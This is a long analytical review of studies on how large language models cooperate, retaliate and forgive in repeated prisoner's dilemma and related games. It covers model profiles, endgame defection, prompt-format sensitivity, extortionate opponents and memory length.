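Every model except Llama 3.3 cooperated more often after the opponent had cooperated than after the opponent had defected. Affonso classifies the models by these two rates, called reciprocation and forgiveness. Claude Opus 4.6 is a "strict reciprocator", with reciprocation above 60 per cent and forgiveness below 10 per cent. Gemini 3 Flash is a "grudge-holder", with reciprocation also above 60 per cent but forgiveness below 3 per cent. GPT-5 Nano is an "unconditional defector", with both rates close to zero.

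Only a few decisions separate some strict reciprocators from grudge-holders. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated after 8 of the 179 defections it faced and Gemini 3 Pro after 5 of 181, yet they are classed as different types. GPT-4.1 cooperated after only 3 of 195, which meets the definition of a grudge-holder, but Affonso lists it as a strict reciprocator. The classification of Gemini 3 Flash has much firmer support, because it cooperated after only about 6 of 1,875 defections.

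Affonso argues that forgiveness rates of 4 to 9 per cent keep two players from being stuck in mutual defection after a single lapse, but ten rounds are too few for such low rates to help much. If Opus 4.6 has a 4.5 per cent chance of cooperating after each defection, and the players are stuck in mutual defection with eight rounds left, it will cooperate at least once about 31 per cent of the time. Otherwise, both players will defect to the end unless the opponent cooperates first.

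The pooled rates also don't show whether the Gemini 3 models hold grudges or start cooperating again once the opponent does. Endgame defection lowers Gemini 3 Pro's reciprocation rate, because it never cooperated in round ten. Without that round, the rate would be about 87 per cent instead of 77.5, close to the rates of the large Claude models, assuming its opponents cooperated about as often in round nine as in earlier rounds.

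Llama 3.3 70B has the strangest profile. It cooperated after 14.3 per cent of its opponents' cooperative moves and 22.2 per cent of their defections, so an opponent could get more cooperation from it by defecting. Two of the study's own programs respond to the opponent in the same contrary way, although Affonso writes that the pattern matches no strategy known in game theory. Pooling different games could create such a pattern if the games in which Llama cooperated most were also those in which its opponents defected most. Pooling is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because Pal and colleagues asked only about the prisoner's dilemma and also saw Llama 3.3 cooperate after being exploited.

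### Three ways to play the last round

Gemini 3 Pro and the large Claude models cooperated at similar rates in the first nine rounds but at very different rates in the last, as this table shows.

| Model | Round 1 | Round 5 | Round 9 | Round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100 | 75.6 | 58.9 | 58.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100 | 79.2 | 55.6 | 56.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 100 | 74.6 | 64.8 | 56.3 |
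| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100 | 73.6 | 60.9 | 32.2 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 86.9 | 65.6 | 54.1 | 0.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 89.7 | 57.4 | 47.1 | 1.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 62.5 | 41.1 | 30.4 | 0.0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 12.8 | 7.0 | 5.5 | 1.0 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 2.4 | 1.9 | 1.3 | 0.5 |

Three of the Claude models cooperated in more than half of their final rounds. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated in 54.1 per cent of its 61 games in round nine and in none of them in round ten. GPT-5 Nano and Gemini 2.0 Flash defected nearly all the time from the start. Affonso treats these patterns as three types, though Claude Sonnet 4.5 falls between two of them. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 shows the same sudden drop as Gemini 3 Pro. So did the full-sized GPT-5 in experiments by Pal and colleagues, though the small GPT-5 models here did not.

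Affonso interprets Gemini's play using the theory of Kreps and colleagues, in which a player builds a reputation for cooperating and then exploits it by defecting at the end. Gemini's written reasons fit this theory, with frequent mentions of trust and reputation up to round nine and talk of defecting in round ten. A simpler explanation is that cooperating for nine rounds and then defecting is the best plan against tit-for-tat, even if the opponent has no doubts about what kind of player Gemini is.

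The difference would matter if these models played each other. If Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Pro cooperated for nine rounds and then each played the last round as it usually does with a cooperative partner, Gemini would finish with 32 points and Claude with 27. The study can't show whether this would happen, because the frontier models played only against programs.

### Does Claude value cooperation for its own sake?

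Affonso suggests that cooperation may be a "terminal value" for the large Claude models, something they pursue for its own sake. The models' written reasons mention fairness and mutual benefit even in round ten, when cooperating can no longer be rewarded. Affonso also accepts that the models may not apply backward induction.

The figure of 57 per cent can't settle this, because it averages over opponents that had been cooperating and opponents that had been defecting. Even a player that followed tit-for-tat to the end would sometimes defect in the last round. In the prisoner's dilemma, it would defect in round ten against three of the 13 programs (always-defect, suspicious tit-for-tat and one of the contrary programs), and against the random program half the time. It would cooperate with the others. If the programs with no stated opening move start by cooperating, its overall cooperation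 rate in round ten would be 73 per cent. Claude's figure is lower, but it also includes games other than the prisoner's dilemma.

Claude Opus 4.6's cooperation in the final round was mostly conditional on the opponent's previous move, as in earlier rounds. By Affonso's counts, it cooperated in 41 of its 72 final rounds, but it cooperated directly after an opponent's defection only 8 times in all 72 games. At least 33 of the 41 final-round cooperations therefore came after the opponent had cooperated in round nine.

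In the last round, conditional cooperation still earns fewer points than defection. Claude may cooperate anyway because it places some value on returning a partner's cooperation, because it copies the previous move by habit, as tit-for-tat does, or because it hasn't noticed that its partner can't retaliate after round ten.

The first step is to split the round-ten choices by opponent. Affonso reports that the large Claude models cooperated 100 per cent of the time with the always-cooperate program in the standard game, which would include the last round. This suggests that they passed up 2 extra points they could have gained by defecting in that round without retaliation. But the evidence is weak because each model played only one game, and tit-for-tat would also have cooperated throughout.

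It would take a different experiment to tell whether a model values cooperation or copies its opponent out of habit. The experimenter could tell the model that its opponent has already cooperated in the final round, then ask how many points each option would earn and whether any later round remains. A model that answered correctly and still cooperated would not be overlooking the end of the game. The experimenter could then increase the number of points the model gives up by cooperating, which ranges from 1 to 4 in Affonso's four versions of the game. If the model cooperated less often when it had more points to lose, it would be weighing cooperation against points rather than following a fixed habit of copying. If the number of points made no difference, the result would fit either a habit or a very strong preference.

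Another approach is to remove the shared future by changing partners. Gao and Raffo (2026), in *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models*, had five small open models play 100 rounds, either with a fixed partner or with partners they were told would keep changing. In an earlier experiment used for comparison, people cooperated 56.1 per cent of the time with fixed partners and 28.5 per cent with changing ones. Most of the models cooperated about as much with changing partners as with fixed ones, or more. With changing partners, Gemma's cooperation fell from 93 to 88 per cent and Phi's rose from 28 to 50 per cent, while Qwen 2.5 cooperated in every round of both versions.

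Qwen's apparent willingness to cooperate for its own sake may just be a preference for the letter B, since cooperation was always "blue" and the model answered with B or Y. Assigning the letters at random, as Affonso did, would rule that out. Combining random letters with changing partners would make a good test for Claude.

### The same instructions in a different layout

A profile measured with one prompt may not hold for another. Affonso planned tests with cover stories, stated goals and personality descriptions but did not run them at scale. In May 2026, Ye, Cao and colleagues published tests of this kind on ten-round games with the standard payoffs in *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*. They extended the analysis that October in *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations*. They ran 30 games per condition with each of four models: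 DeepSeek V3.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5.

Ye and colleagues gave each model a persona, a short description of the character it should play. The persona was a strategic player who wants the highest long-term payoff, studies the opponent for patterns to exploit, and stays competitive. They wrote it as prose, as a bulleted list and as a small table. The table below shows how much cooperation changed between these formats, in percentage points, when two copies of a model with the same persona played each other.

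| Model | From prose to list | From prose to table | From list to table |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | −75.2 | −1.2 | +74.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −77.7 | −14.3 | +63.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | −35.7 | −36.0 | −0.3 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | −1.3 | −7.7 | −6.3 |

Two copies of GPT-5.2 cooperated 98.2 per cent of the time with the prose persona and 23.0 per cent with the list. Each copy earned about 15 points less per game with the list.

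Ye and colleagues describe the three versions as having the same content, which is nearly true. The prose asks the player to gain an advantage "while staying competitive", whereas the list and the table make being strategic and competitive a separate instruction. The comparison between list and table is therefore cleaner, since both contain the same four instructions word for word. GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated far more with the table than with the list, so the layout must have mattered to them. Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated equally little with both, so its drop from the prose version may come from the wording. (One technical detail could also play a part. If an answer was still unreadable after a second try, the program recorded a defection, so a format that produced messier answers would have seemed less cooperative.)

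A smaller change in either player can produce swings this large. If two players never forgive, and each cooperates in round one with a probability of one half, they both cooperate throughout in only one game out of four. In the other three, at least one player defects in round one, and nobody cooperates after that. They cooperate in little more than a quarter of all rounds, although each opens by cooperating half the time. Most of the models in Affonso's study almost never forgave, so a modest change in how they open a game could also cause a large swing in cooperation.

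In the May paper, Ye and colleagues report that GPT-5.2, playing against a program that always cooperates, earned 2.00 points more per round with the table than with the prose. Cooperating with that program earns 3 points and defecting earns 5, so the largest possible gap is 2. GPT-5.2 must therefore have defected in almost every round with the table and almost none with the prose. Yet when two copies of GPT-5.2 played each other with the table, they cooperated about 97 per cent of the time.

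Ye and colleagues conclude from such contrasts that interaction between models can amplify or dampen the effect of a prompt. That can't be the whole explanation here, because the history is empty in round one and only the prompt could reveal whether the other player is a program or a copy of the model. A model that opens by defecting against one and cooperating with the other must be responding to some other difference between the two set-ups, possibly the wording of the history. In the tests of memory format, at least, the prompts called a program "Opponent" and a copy "Other agent".

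Claude Haiku 4.5 is in both studies, and its 77.7-point swing is larger than the 70-point gap between the most and least cooperative of Affonso's 25 models. Haiku's profile in the table above may still be accurate, because Affonso gave the models no persona, and an instruction to look for patterns to exploit may make cooperation unusually fragile. But random letters and a shuffled order of options control only for a preference for certain letters or positions, so they don't show whether a model would keep its place in the ranking if the rules were laid out differently.

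### Framing, memory format and familiar names

Changing the description of the game had smaller effects. Ye and colleagues compared a textbook description with a moral one, in which the options were to cooperate fairly or to exploit the other person for personal gain. The moral version raised cooperation between copies of GPT-5.2 by 19.3 percentage points and between copies of DeepSeek V3.2 by 2.2. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash showed no statistically significant change. A third version, worded in terms of risk and vulnerability, raised cooperation by 3.3 points for Haiku and lowered it by 6.7 for DeepSeek.

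The result for GPT-5.2 is hard to reconcile with the persona test. If the moral description added 19.3 points, cooperation under the textbook description was at most 80.7 per cent. Yet with the same prose persona, cooperation in the persona test was 98.2 per cent. Some other part of the set-up must have differed, and it changed cooperation by at least 17 points, nearly as much as the moral description did.

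The format of the history mattered least. Ye and colleagues presented past moves as a table or as sentences, with or without summary statistics. In games between copies of the same model, the largest statistically significant change was 6.2 points, again for GPT-5.2. The change for Gemini 2.5 Flash was as large as 13.8 points, but its games varied too much to rule out chance.

All of these prompts except the moral one called the options "Cooperate" and "Defect". *Impact of Task Phrasing on Presumptions in Large Language Models* (Ong, 2026) shows how much familiar names can affect a model's choice. Ong gave GPT-4o and Mistral-Nemo the prisoner's dilemma with prison sentences as payoffs, and then a version with the consequences of the two options swapped. In the swapped game, "cooperate" is the selfish move, so a model that follows the stated rules should change its answer.

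When the prompt named the game, both models chose "cooperate" in all 20 first rounds of each version, whether or not Ong asked them to reason first. When the prompt omitted the name but kept the prisoners and the options "cooperate" and "defect", GPT-4o switched to "defect" in 70 per cent of the swapped games when it answered directly, but in only 35 per cent when it reasoned first. In its reasoning, it recognised the prisoner's dilemma and filled in some of the usual payoffs from memory. When the prompt used choices X and Y and losses in dollars, both models mostly adapted to the payoffs. When it reasoned first, GPT-4o chose Y in 5 per cent of the standard games and in all of the swapped ones.

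Both models are old, and Ong recorded only first-round choices, but the experiment still supports Affonso's decision to use neutral letters. In the replies that Affonso prints, the models call the options cooperation and defection, although the prompt never does, so they recognised the prisoner's dilemma from its payoffs despite the letters. The profiles may therefore partly reflect what a model has read about this particular game.

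### Playing in another language

*Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the language of the prompt affects play. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Mistral Large played ten-round prisoner's dilemmas in English and Vietnamese, with neutral option names and personas described as cooperative or selfish. The researchers also multiplied all payoffs by 0.1 or by 10, which does not change the best choice in any situation.

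When the numbers became smaller, GPT-4o defected more and Mistral Large defected less, while Claude showed no clear pattern. Pairs of GPT-4o and Mistral players with cooperative personas defected much more in Vietnamese than in English. Huynh and colleagues suggest that a model may follow the cultural norms in its training texts for the language being used.

A model's cooperation rate could also differ between languages because it understands the rules less well in one of them. The payoffs in this experiment were penalties, so lower was better. With the smallest payoffs and a Vietnamese prompt, Claude 3.5 Haiku seemed to misread the numbers and aim for the highest penalties. Quizzing the model about the rules in each language, as Fontana and colleagues did in English, would help distinguish misunderstandings from differences in norms.

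Huynh and colleagues also tried to identify the models' strategies, this time including Arabic, Chinese and French. They trained a classifier on artificial games played by four strategies (always cooperating, always defecting, tit-for-tat and win-stay-lose-shift) and applied it to the models' games. The main text reports the most unconditional defection with Arabic prompts, followed by Vietnamese, but the appendix reports the most unconditional defection in English and the most unconditional cooperation in Vietnamese. Strategies are also hard to identify in cooperative games, because three of the four make the same moves until someone defects.

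The language effect is clearer in Huynh and colleagues' three-player public goods games. With cooperative personas, GPT-4o contributed much more often in English than in Vietnamese, while Mistral Large contributed about equally often in both. With selfish personas, all three models contributed at most about 2 per cent of the time in either language.

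## Small models against extortionate and generous opponents

A player scores best against tit-for-tat by cooperating until the last round, and against an always-defect program by defecting throughout. The choice is harder against an extortionate opponent, because cooperating earns the player the most points available but earns the opponent even more. Jung and colleagues used extortionate programs and their generous counterparts to test whether five small language models treat fair and unfair partners differently.

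### How one player can fix the relation between two scores

*Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent* (Press and Dyson, 2012) describes the kind of strategy these programs use. The player looks only at the last round and cooperates with a probability that depends on which of the four outcomes occurred. Press and Dyson proved that, with the right four probabilities, the two players' average scores in a long game obey a fixed linear relation whatever the other player does, even if that player remembers more rounds. They called these strategies zero-determinant, after a step in their proof.

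With the standard payoffs of 3, 5, 0 and 1, the relation for extortion is

extortioner's average − 1 = χ × (other player's average − 1).

The 1 is the score for mutual defection, and χ, the extortion factor, is greater than 1. With a factor of 3, the extortioner gains three points above the mutual-defection score for every point the other player gains above it. Tit-for-tat is the fair version, with a factor of 1, and keeps the two players' average scores equal.

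The table shows how the relation arises for one strategy with a factor of 3. The third column is the extortioner's chance of cooperating next minus its last move, with cooperation counted as 1 and defection as 0.

| Last round | Chance that the extortioner cooperates next | Change from its last move | (Extortioner's points − 1) − 3 × (other's points − 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 9/13 | −4/13 | 2 − 6 = −4 |
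| Only the extortioner cooperated | 0 | −13/13 | −1 − 12 = −13 |
| Only the other player cooperated | 7/13 | +7/13 | 4 + 3 = 7 |
| Neither cooperated | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Over a long game the changes must average zero, because the extortioner's cooperation rate can't rise or fall forever. Each number in the last column is 13 times the change beside it, so the last column must also average zero. This is the relation above, and it holds only approximately in a game of 30 rounds.

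A player who always cooperates with this extortioner averages 1.91 points a round, and the extortioner averages 3.73. If the player cooperates at random half the time, the averages are 1.52 and 2.56. If the player always defects, both average 1. The player can therefore raise its own score only by raising the extortioner's score three times as much.

Stewart and Plotkin (2013), in *From extortion to generosity, evolution in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, studied generous strategies, which tie the relation to the score for mutual cooperation instead:

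3 − other player's average = χ × (3 − generous player's average).

Here χ is less than 1. If χ is one third, the generous player's score falls short of 3 by three times as much as the other player's. In their simulations, where successful strategies spread through a population, generous strategies replaced extortionate ones unless the population was very small.

Jung and colleagues took their four programs from an earlier experiment with people. This table gives the long-run average points implied by the programs' probabilities, with the player's first and the program's second.

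| Program | Player always cooperates | Player always defects |
|---|---|---|
| Strong extortion | 1.91, 3.73 | 1.00, 1.00 |
| Mild extortion | 2.54, 3.31 | 1.00, 1.00 |
| Mild generosity | 3.00, 3.00 | 1.57, 0.86 |
| Strong generosity | 3.00, 3.00 | 2.23, 0.69 |

In a long game, constant cooperation earns the most points against all four programs. In a game with a known end, the best plan is to cooperate until the last round and then defect. This plan is harder to discover against the extortionate programs. Both open with a defection and never cooperate after the player has defected, so the player must first cooperate with a defector. The generous programs open by cooperating and always cooperate after the player has cooperated.

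### How people responded

In *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner’s dilemma*, Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski (2014) had 60 biology students each play 60 rounds against one of the four programs. The students knew the game would last many rounds but not how many, and the researchers did not tell them that their opponent was a computer. Each point was worth 10 euro cents, according to a later reanalysis, *Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games*.

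People cooperated in 34.2 per cent of rounds against the extortionate programs and 67.7 per cent against the generous ones. They cooperated after 81.1 per cent of the programs' cooperative moves and 22.0 per cent of their defections. Cooperation with the generous programs rose from 53.0 per cent in the first ten rounds to 76.0 per cent in the last ten. Cooperation with the extortionate programs rose only from 30.3 to 39.7 per cent, which could be due to chance.

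The extortionate programs beat their human opponents but earned less than the generous programs. The strong and mild extortioners averaged 1.92 and 2.08 points a round, while both generous programs averaged about 2.35.

Hilbe and colleagues interpret people's refusal to cooperate with extortioners as punishment for unfairness. Against the strong extortioner, people who cooperated ten percentage points less earned about 0.11 points less per round and reduced the program's payoff by about 0.29. More than half of the participants also said that equality affected their decisions. Hilbe and colleagues doubt that people simply lacked time to learn, because all four programs were equally complex and offered similar rewards for cooperating.

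But tit-for-tat, which merely copies the opponent's last move, would behave in much the same way without caring about fairness. It and a generous program would cooperate with each other in all 30 rounds. Against an extortionate program, it would retaliate after the opening defection, and the two would soon settle into mutual defection. On average, it would cooperate with the extortionate programs in about 11 per cent of rounds.

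A follow-up experiment suggests that learning time and beliefs about the opponent both affect how often people cooperate with each program. In *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2016), 256 students played against the strong versions of the two programs for 60 or 500 rounds, and only some of them knew that they faced a computer. Students who played 500 rounds and knew about the computer cooperated about equally often with the extortionate program (68.4 per cent) and the generous one (64.5 per cent), and the extortionate program earned more. In the other three conditions, people cooperated more with the generous program.

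Press and Dyson anticipated why a player's beliefs about the opponent matter. Refusing to cooperate can be sensible if the extortioner might respond by lowering its demand, but a fixed program will never lower it.

### What the five models did

Jung and colleagues tested three reasoning models and two instruction-tuned models, which developers train to follow instructions without a long chain of reasoning first. All five had between 7 and 12 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading commercial models. Each model played 50 games of 30 rounds against each program, for a total of 6,000 decisions. The prompt included the exact number of rounds and an instruction to maximize the model's total score. The reasoning models wrote out their thinking before choosing, while the instruction-tuned models gave a reason of under 100 words.

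The experiment used two measures:

- **Regime discrimination** is the model's cooperation rate with the generous programs minus its cooperation rate with the extortionate ones.
- **Conditional cooperation drop** is how often the model cooperates after mutual cooperation minus how often it cooperates after being exploited, meaning that it cooperated and the program defected.

The drop differs from the gap between the reciprocation and forgiveness rates because it leaves out every round that follows the model's own defection.

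| Model | Type | Regime discrimination | Conditional cooperation drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | Reasoning | +0.53 | +0.93 |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 7B | Reasoning | +0.33 | +0.47 |
| Olmo 3 7B Think | Reasoning | +0.02 | +0.09 |
| Gemma 3 12B | Instruction-tuned | +0.07 | +0.14 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Instruction-tuned | −0.12 | −0.28 |

For comparison, people in Hilbe and colleagues' experiment had a regime discrimination of about +0.34, though they played longer games with an unknown end. Tit-for-tat should score about +0.89, with a drop of 1. Constant cooperation scores zero on both measures.

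Qwen3 retaliated strongly. Its cooperation rate was 0.93 lower after rounds in which the program exploited it than after mutually cooperative rounds, so it must have cooperated after at most 7 per cent of the former and at least 93 per cent of the latter. Against extortion, the reasoning models' games ended near mutual defection, with about 1 point a round for each player. Jung and colleagues call this a failure of coordination, and it lowered the models' scores. Against the strong extortioner, a player who cooperated in all 30 rounds would expect about 55 points, compared with about 32.5 for tit-for-tat. But tit-for-tat also ends in mutual defection here, so the outcome alone doesn't show that Qwen3 was short-sighted.

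Llama did the opposite, cooperating more often after being exploited than after mutual cooperation, by 28 percentage points, and more often with the extortionate programs than with the generous ones. Jung and colleagues describe the instruction-tuned models' behaviour as "passive compliance", a reluctance to retaliate that leaves them open to exploitation. That doesn't fit Llama well, because its score of −0.28 means it defected after at least 28 per cent of mutually cooperative rounds, when a merely compliant player would have kept cooperating. The label suits Gemma better, although its near-zero scores could also come from choosing at random.

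Both measures give higher scores for retaliation, which doesn't always earn more points. The plan that earns the most against these programs is to cooperate for 29 rounds and defect in the thirtieth, but it would score zero for regime discrimination. An extortioner's opponent also earns more the further the two move away from mutual defection, so a model that lets itself be exploited can earn more points than one that retaliates.

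### Qwen3's calculation

The main evidence for short-sightedness is Qwen3's written reasoning. In round three of one game, it let *p* stand for the probability that the opponent would cooperate and compared its two options:

- Cooperating earns 3 points if the opponent cooperates and nothing otherwise, so it earns 3*p* on average.
- Defecting earns 5 points if the opponent cooperates and 1 otherwise, so it earns 5*p* + (1 − *p*) = 4*p* + 1 on average.

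Qwen3 chose to defect because, if the opponent cooperates with probability *p*, the expected score is 4*p* + 1 for defecting and 3*p* for cooperating, and the first is larger for every possible *p*. In an example from round fourteen, it estimated from the history that *p* was about 0.5 and calculated an expected 3 points for defecting and 1.5 for cooperating.

The arithmetic is correct for a single round, and for a whole game if the opponent ignores the player's moves, as the random programs of Fontana and colleagues did. But the four programs here respond to each move, so Qwen3's choice also changes *p* in the next round.

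Suppose the strong extortioner is equally likely to cooperate or defect, as in round fourteen. Defecting earns the player 1.5 points more in that round, but the program is then certain to defect in the next one. If the player cooperates, the program's chance of cooperating next is 9/13 or 7/13, depending on its own previous move, or about 62 per cent on average. When the program cooperates, a player who also cooperates gets 3 points more than if the program had defected, and a player who defects gets 4 more. Cooperating is therefore worth at least 1.85 points in the next round, which exceeds the 1.5 points lost. With strong generosity the later gain is larger, at about 2.2 points.

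Qwen3's calculation does not include the last round and would give the same result in a game with no known end. It is therefore not backward induction, although a player who reasoned backward from round thirty would also defect in round three.

Jung and colleagues report that Qwen3 often made this calculation, but it can't have determined most of Qwen3's moves. A player who always acted on it would never cooperate, whereas Qwen3 nearly always cooperated after a round of mutual cooperation. The quoted passages explain some of its defections, but it would be useful to know how often Qwen3 made the same calculation and then cooperated.

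### A reminder about the total

To test whether Qwen3 could look further ahead, Jung and colleagues added one sentence to its prompt, a reminder that the best strategy for a single round might not produce the highest total over the whole game. Qwen3's regime discrimination rose from +0.53 to +0.80. The improvement came from play against generous programs, where cooperation now stayed high. Against extortionate programs, cooperation collapsed quickly with or without the reminder.

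The paper's summary table makes the reminder's effect on Qwen3 look larger than it is, because it lists Qwen3's score of +0.80 beside the baseline average for all three reasoning models, +0.29. Qwen3 gained 0.27 over its own baseline, not the 0.51 the table implies. For the same reason, the table makes the reminder seem harmful to Llama, the only other model tested with it. Llama's regime discrimination with the reminder was −0.10, which is below the instruction-tuned models' baseline average of −0.03 but slightly above Llama's own baseline of −0.12. Jung and colleagues write that the reminder helped several reasoning models, but Qwen3 is the only reasoning model in their reminder results.

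Even a gain of 0.27 is large for a sentence that added no facts about the game, since the original prompt already included the number of rounds and the goal of maximizing the total score. Qwen3 apparently had the information it needed but didn't always use it.

Qwen3's conditional cooperation drop hardly changed, from +0.93 to +0.91, so the reminder probably affected something this measure misses. Qwen3 may have opened with cooperation more often, returned to it sooner after defecting, or stopped its occasional defections against a cooperative partner. A player who defects after only 7 per cent of mutually cooperative rounds will still defect at least once in nearly nine out of ten games of this length, and the generous programs usually respond to a defection by defecting.

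Jung and colleagues conclude that Qwen3 could already reciprocate and that its time horizon caused the failure. Its baseline drop supports the claim that it could reciprocate. The claim about time horizon is less certain, because a player who had fully taken account of later rounds and worked out how the programs respond would have cooperated with the extortioners too. Instead, the reminder moved Qwen3 closer to tit-for-tat and further from the human figure of +0.34. However, people also had trouble finding the best reply to extortion, even in 60 rounds.

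The sentence may also have worked as a hint, as the remark about mistakes may have done with GPT-4. A model that reads a warning against maximizing immediate payoffs could guess that the experimenter wants cooperation. Testing against random opponents would distinguish the two explanations, because cooperating with them never brings a later reward. A model that was thinking about later rounds would still defect against them, while one that took the sentence as a hint would cooperate more.

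### Does reasoning make models short-sighted?

Jung and colleagues conclude that, in general, instruction-tuned models comply too easily and reasoning models give too much weight to the current round. They tested only two instruction-tuned models and three reasoning models, so the averages depend heavily on which models they chose. Olmo, a reasoning model, scored closer to the instruction-tuned Gemma than to either of the other reasoning models on both measures. Those other two, Qwen3 and the DeepSeek model, responded to their opponents, but both are built on Alibaba's Qwen models. The study didn't test any model with reasoning both on and off, which would have separated the effect of reasoning from other differences between developers.

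Larger models don't show the same contrast. In *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation*, de Melo, Feng and colleagues (2026) had models play 20-round games against one extortionate and one generous program, and also varied the opponent's stated reputation and facial expressions. They compared three older models without built-in reasoning to three newer reasoning models from the same developers. The table shows how strongly each model's cooperation depended on the program's strategy, measured by partial eta squared. This statistic runs from 0 to 1 and gives the share of variation that the strategy explains after excluding variation explained by the other manipulated factors.

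| Developer | Older model | Newer reasoning model |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude 3.5 Sonnet: 0.957 | Claude Sonnet 4.6: 0.954 |
| OpenAI | GPT-4o: 0.717 | GPT-5.2: 0.685 |
| Google | Gemini 2.0 Flash: 0.318 | Gemini 3 Flash: 0.863 |

Google's older model was the only one that responded much less to the opponent than its successor did. Without any reminder, the newer models together cooperated 91.2 per cent of the time with the generous program and 17.7 per cent with the extortionate one, a gap of about 74 percentage points. Their written reasons also considered future rounds, which Qwen3 left out. In one game, Gemini 3 Flash noted that 19 rounds remained and accepted the risk of a lower payoff to show that it was willing to cooperate. In the final round, when there were no future rounds to consider, GPT-5.2 defected against the generous program in every game, while Claude Sonnet 4.6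 always cooperated.

The older models did show a weakness in the harmony game, where cooperating earns a player more whatever the opponent does. They cooperated only about 60 per cent of the time, often because they matched a defecting opponent, while the newer models always cooperated. Some of the older models' apparent skill at reciprocity may therefore have been copying. But de Melo and colleagues point out that the two generations also differ in size and training, so reasoning may not explain the difference.

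The best support for a link between reasoning and defection comes from games with only one round. In *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, Li and Shirado (2025) ran a one-round prisoner's dilemma 100 times with each model. GPT-4o cooperated 95 times, and OpenAI's reasoning model o1 only 16 times. Gemini 2.0 Flash cooperated 96 times and its reasoning version 3 times. But Claude 3.7 Sonnet cooperated 100 times without extended thinking and 96 times with it, and DeepSeek's models almost never cooperated, with or without reasoning. Defecting for more points is correct in this game, not short-sighted, because there is no later round. A habit of defecting learned on such problems could cause trouble in a repeated game, but only if the model fails to notice that the game repeats.

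The thinking modes of Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash hardly changed cooperation in Affonso's ten-round games, but they raised the models' scores in two other games that test how many steps ahead a player reasons.

Llama's odd response to exploitation may come more from its own training than from instruction tuning in general. De Melo and colleagues also tested Llama 4 Scout, which responded weakly to the program's strategy and in some conditions cooperated more with the extortioner. Llama 3.3 had shown a similar reversal in Affonso's games, where it cooperated more often after a defection than after cooperation. Claude 3.5 Sonnet also lacks built-in reasoning, but it cooperated readily with the generous program and played much like tit-for-tat against the extortioner.

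## How a longer record of past moves affects forgiveness

Most of the experiments described so far put every past move in the prompt, which in a ten-round game means at most nine rounds. *The Memory Curse* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) varied this record from 0 to 80 rounds and found that models often cooperated less when they could see more past rounds.

The researchers tested seven open models in four games, in which each model played with copies of itself. In the prompt, they set the long-run total as the goal, asked for a short written explanation before each move, and said that every round had a 99 per cent chance of being followed by another. The games lasted up to 500 rounds, and the researchers ran each combination of model, game and record length three times.

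Backward induction does not apply to these games, because the players never know that a round is the last. A player who defects gains once but risks losing cooperation over an expected 99 more rounds. The results therefore don't apply to endgame defection, and the players had more reason to forgive than they would in round eight of ten. They still help in judging how a model reacts to a defection while many rounds remain. For ten-round games, the comparisons between records of one and about ten rounds are the relevant ones, since a longer record can't arise.

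### The prisoner's dilemma

In the prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperation earned each player 200 points, mutual defection earned each 100, and defecting against a cooperator earned the defector 300. With no record of past moves, cooperation ranged from 2.7 per cent for Gemma 3 12B to 81.7 per cent for Mistral 7B. Five of the seven models cooperated at or near 100 per cent of the time at every record length from one round up. These were Gemma 3 12B, GPT-OSS-120B (the larger of two open models from OpenAI), Llama 3.3 70B, Llama 4 Scout and Qwen2.5-Coder 32B. The table shows cooperation rates for the other two, in per cent, including a separate test in which the models answered without written reasoning.

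| Past rounds visible | GPT-OSS-20B, with reasoning | GPT-OSS-20B, without | Mistral 7B, with reasoning | Mistral 7B, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 47.4 | 87.0 | 81.7 | 100.0 |
| 1 | 99.1 | 99.1 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| 2 | 92.1 | 96.8 | 96.9 | 100.0 |
| 3 | 84.9 | 95.4 | 96.9 | 96.4 |
| 5 | 36.2 | 85.4 | 93.6 | 100.0 |
| 10 | 23.4 | 58.9 | 95.5 | 100.0 |
| 20 | 16.7 | 71.4 | 94.3 | 100.0 |
| 40 | 12.3 | 30.5 | 91.3 | 100.0 |
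| 80 | 20.6 | 25.3 | 85.3 | 100.0 |

With reasoning, GPT-OSS-20B fell from 92.1 per cent when it could see two past rounds to 20.6 per cent when it could see eighty. Most of the fall came as the visible history grew from three rounds to five, which is within the length of a ten-round game. Mistral declined much less.

The other five models, which Liu and colleagues call "memory immune" in this game, had almost nothing to forgive. In nearly every condition their average score was exactly 200.00 points a round, which is possible only if nobody ever defected. With written reasoning, the only exceptions were Llama 3.3 with five rounds visible (199.80) and Qwen with eighty (199.90). Losses that small allow only a few defections, so both models evidently resumed cooperating.

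Gemma 3 12B plays very differently when its games contain defections. In *Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games*, Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube (2026) had two copies play 30 rounds with the whole record visible, and reversed 10 per cent of their moves at random. Although the prompt mentioned that players could sometimes take an unintended action, copies whose only goal was the highest payoff returned to cooperation just 9 per cent of the time after both had defected. This rate was 22 per cent when the players could also message each other every round.

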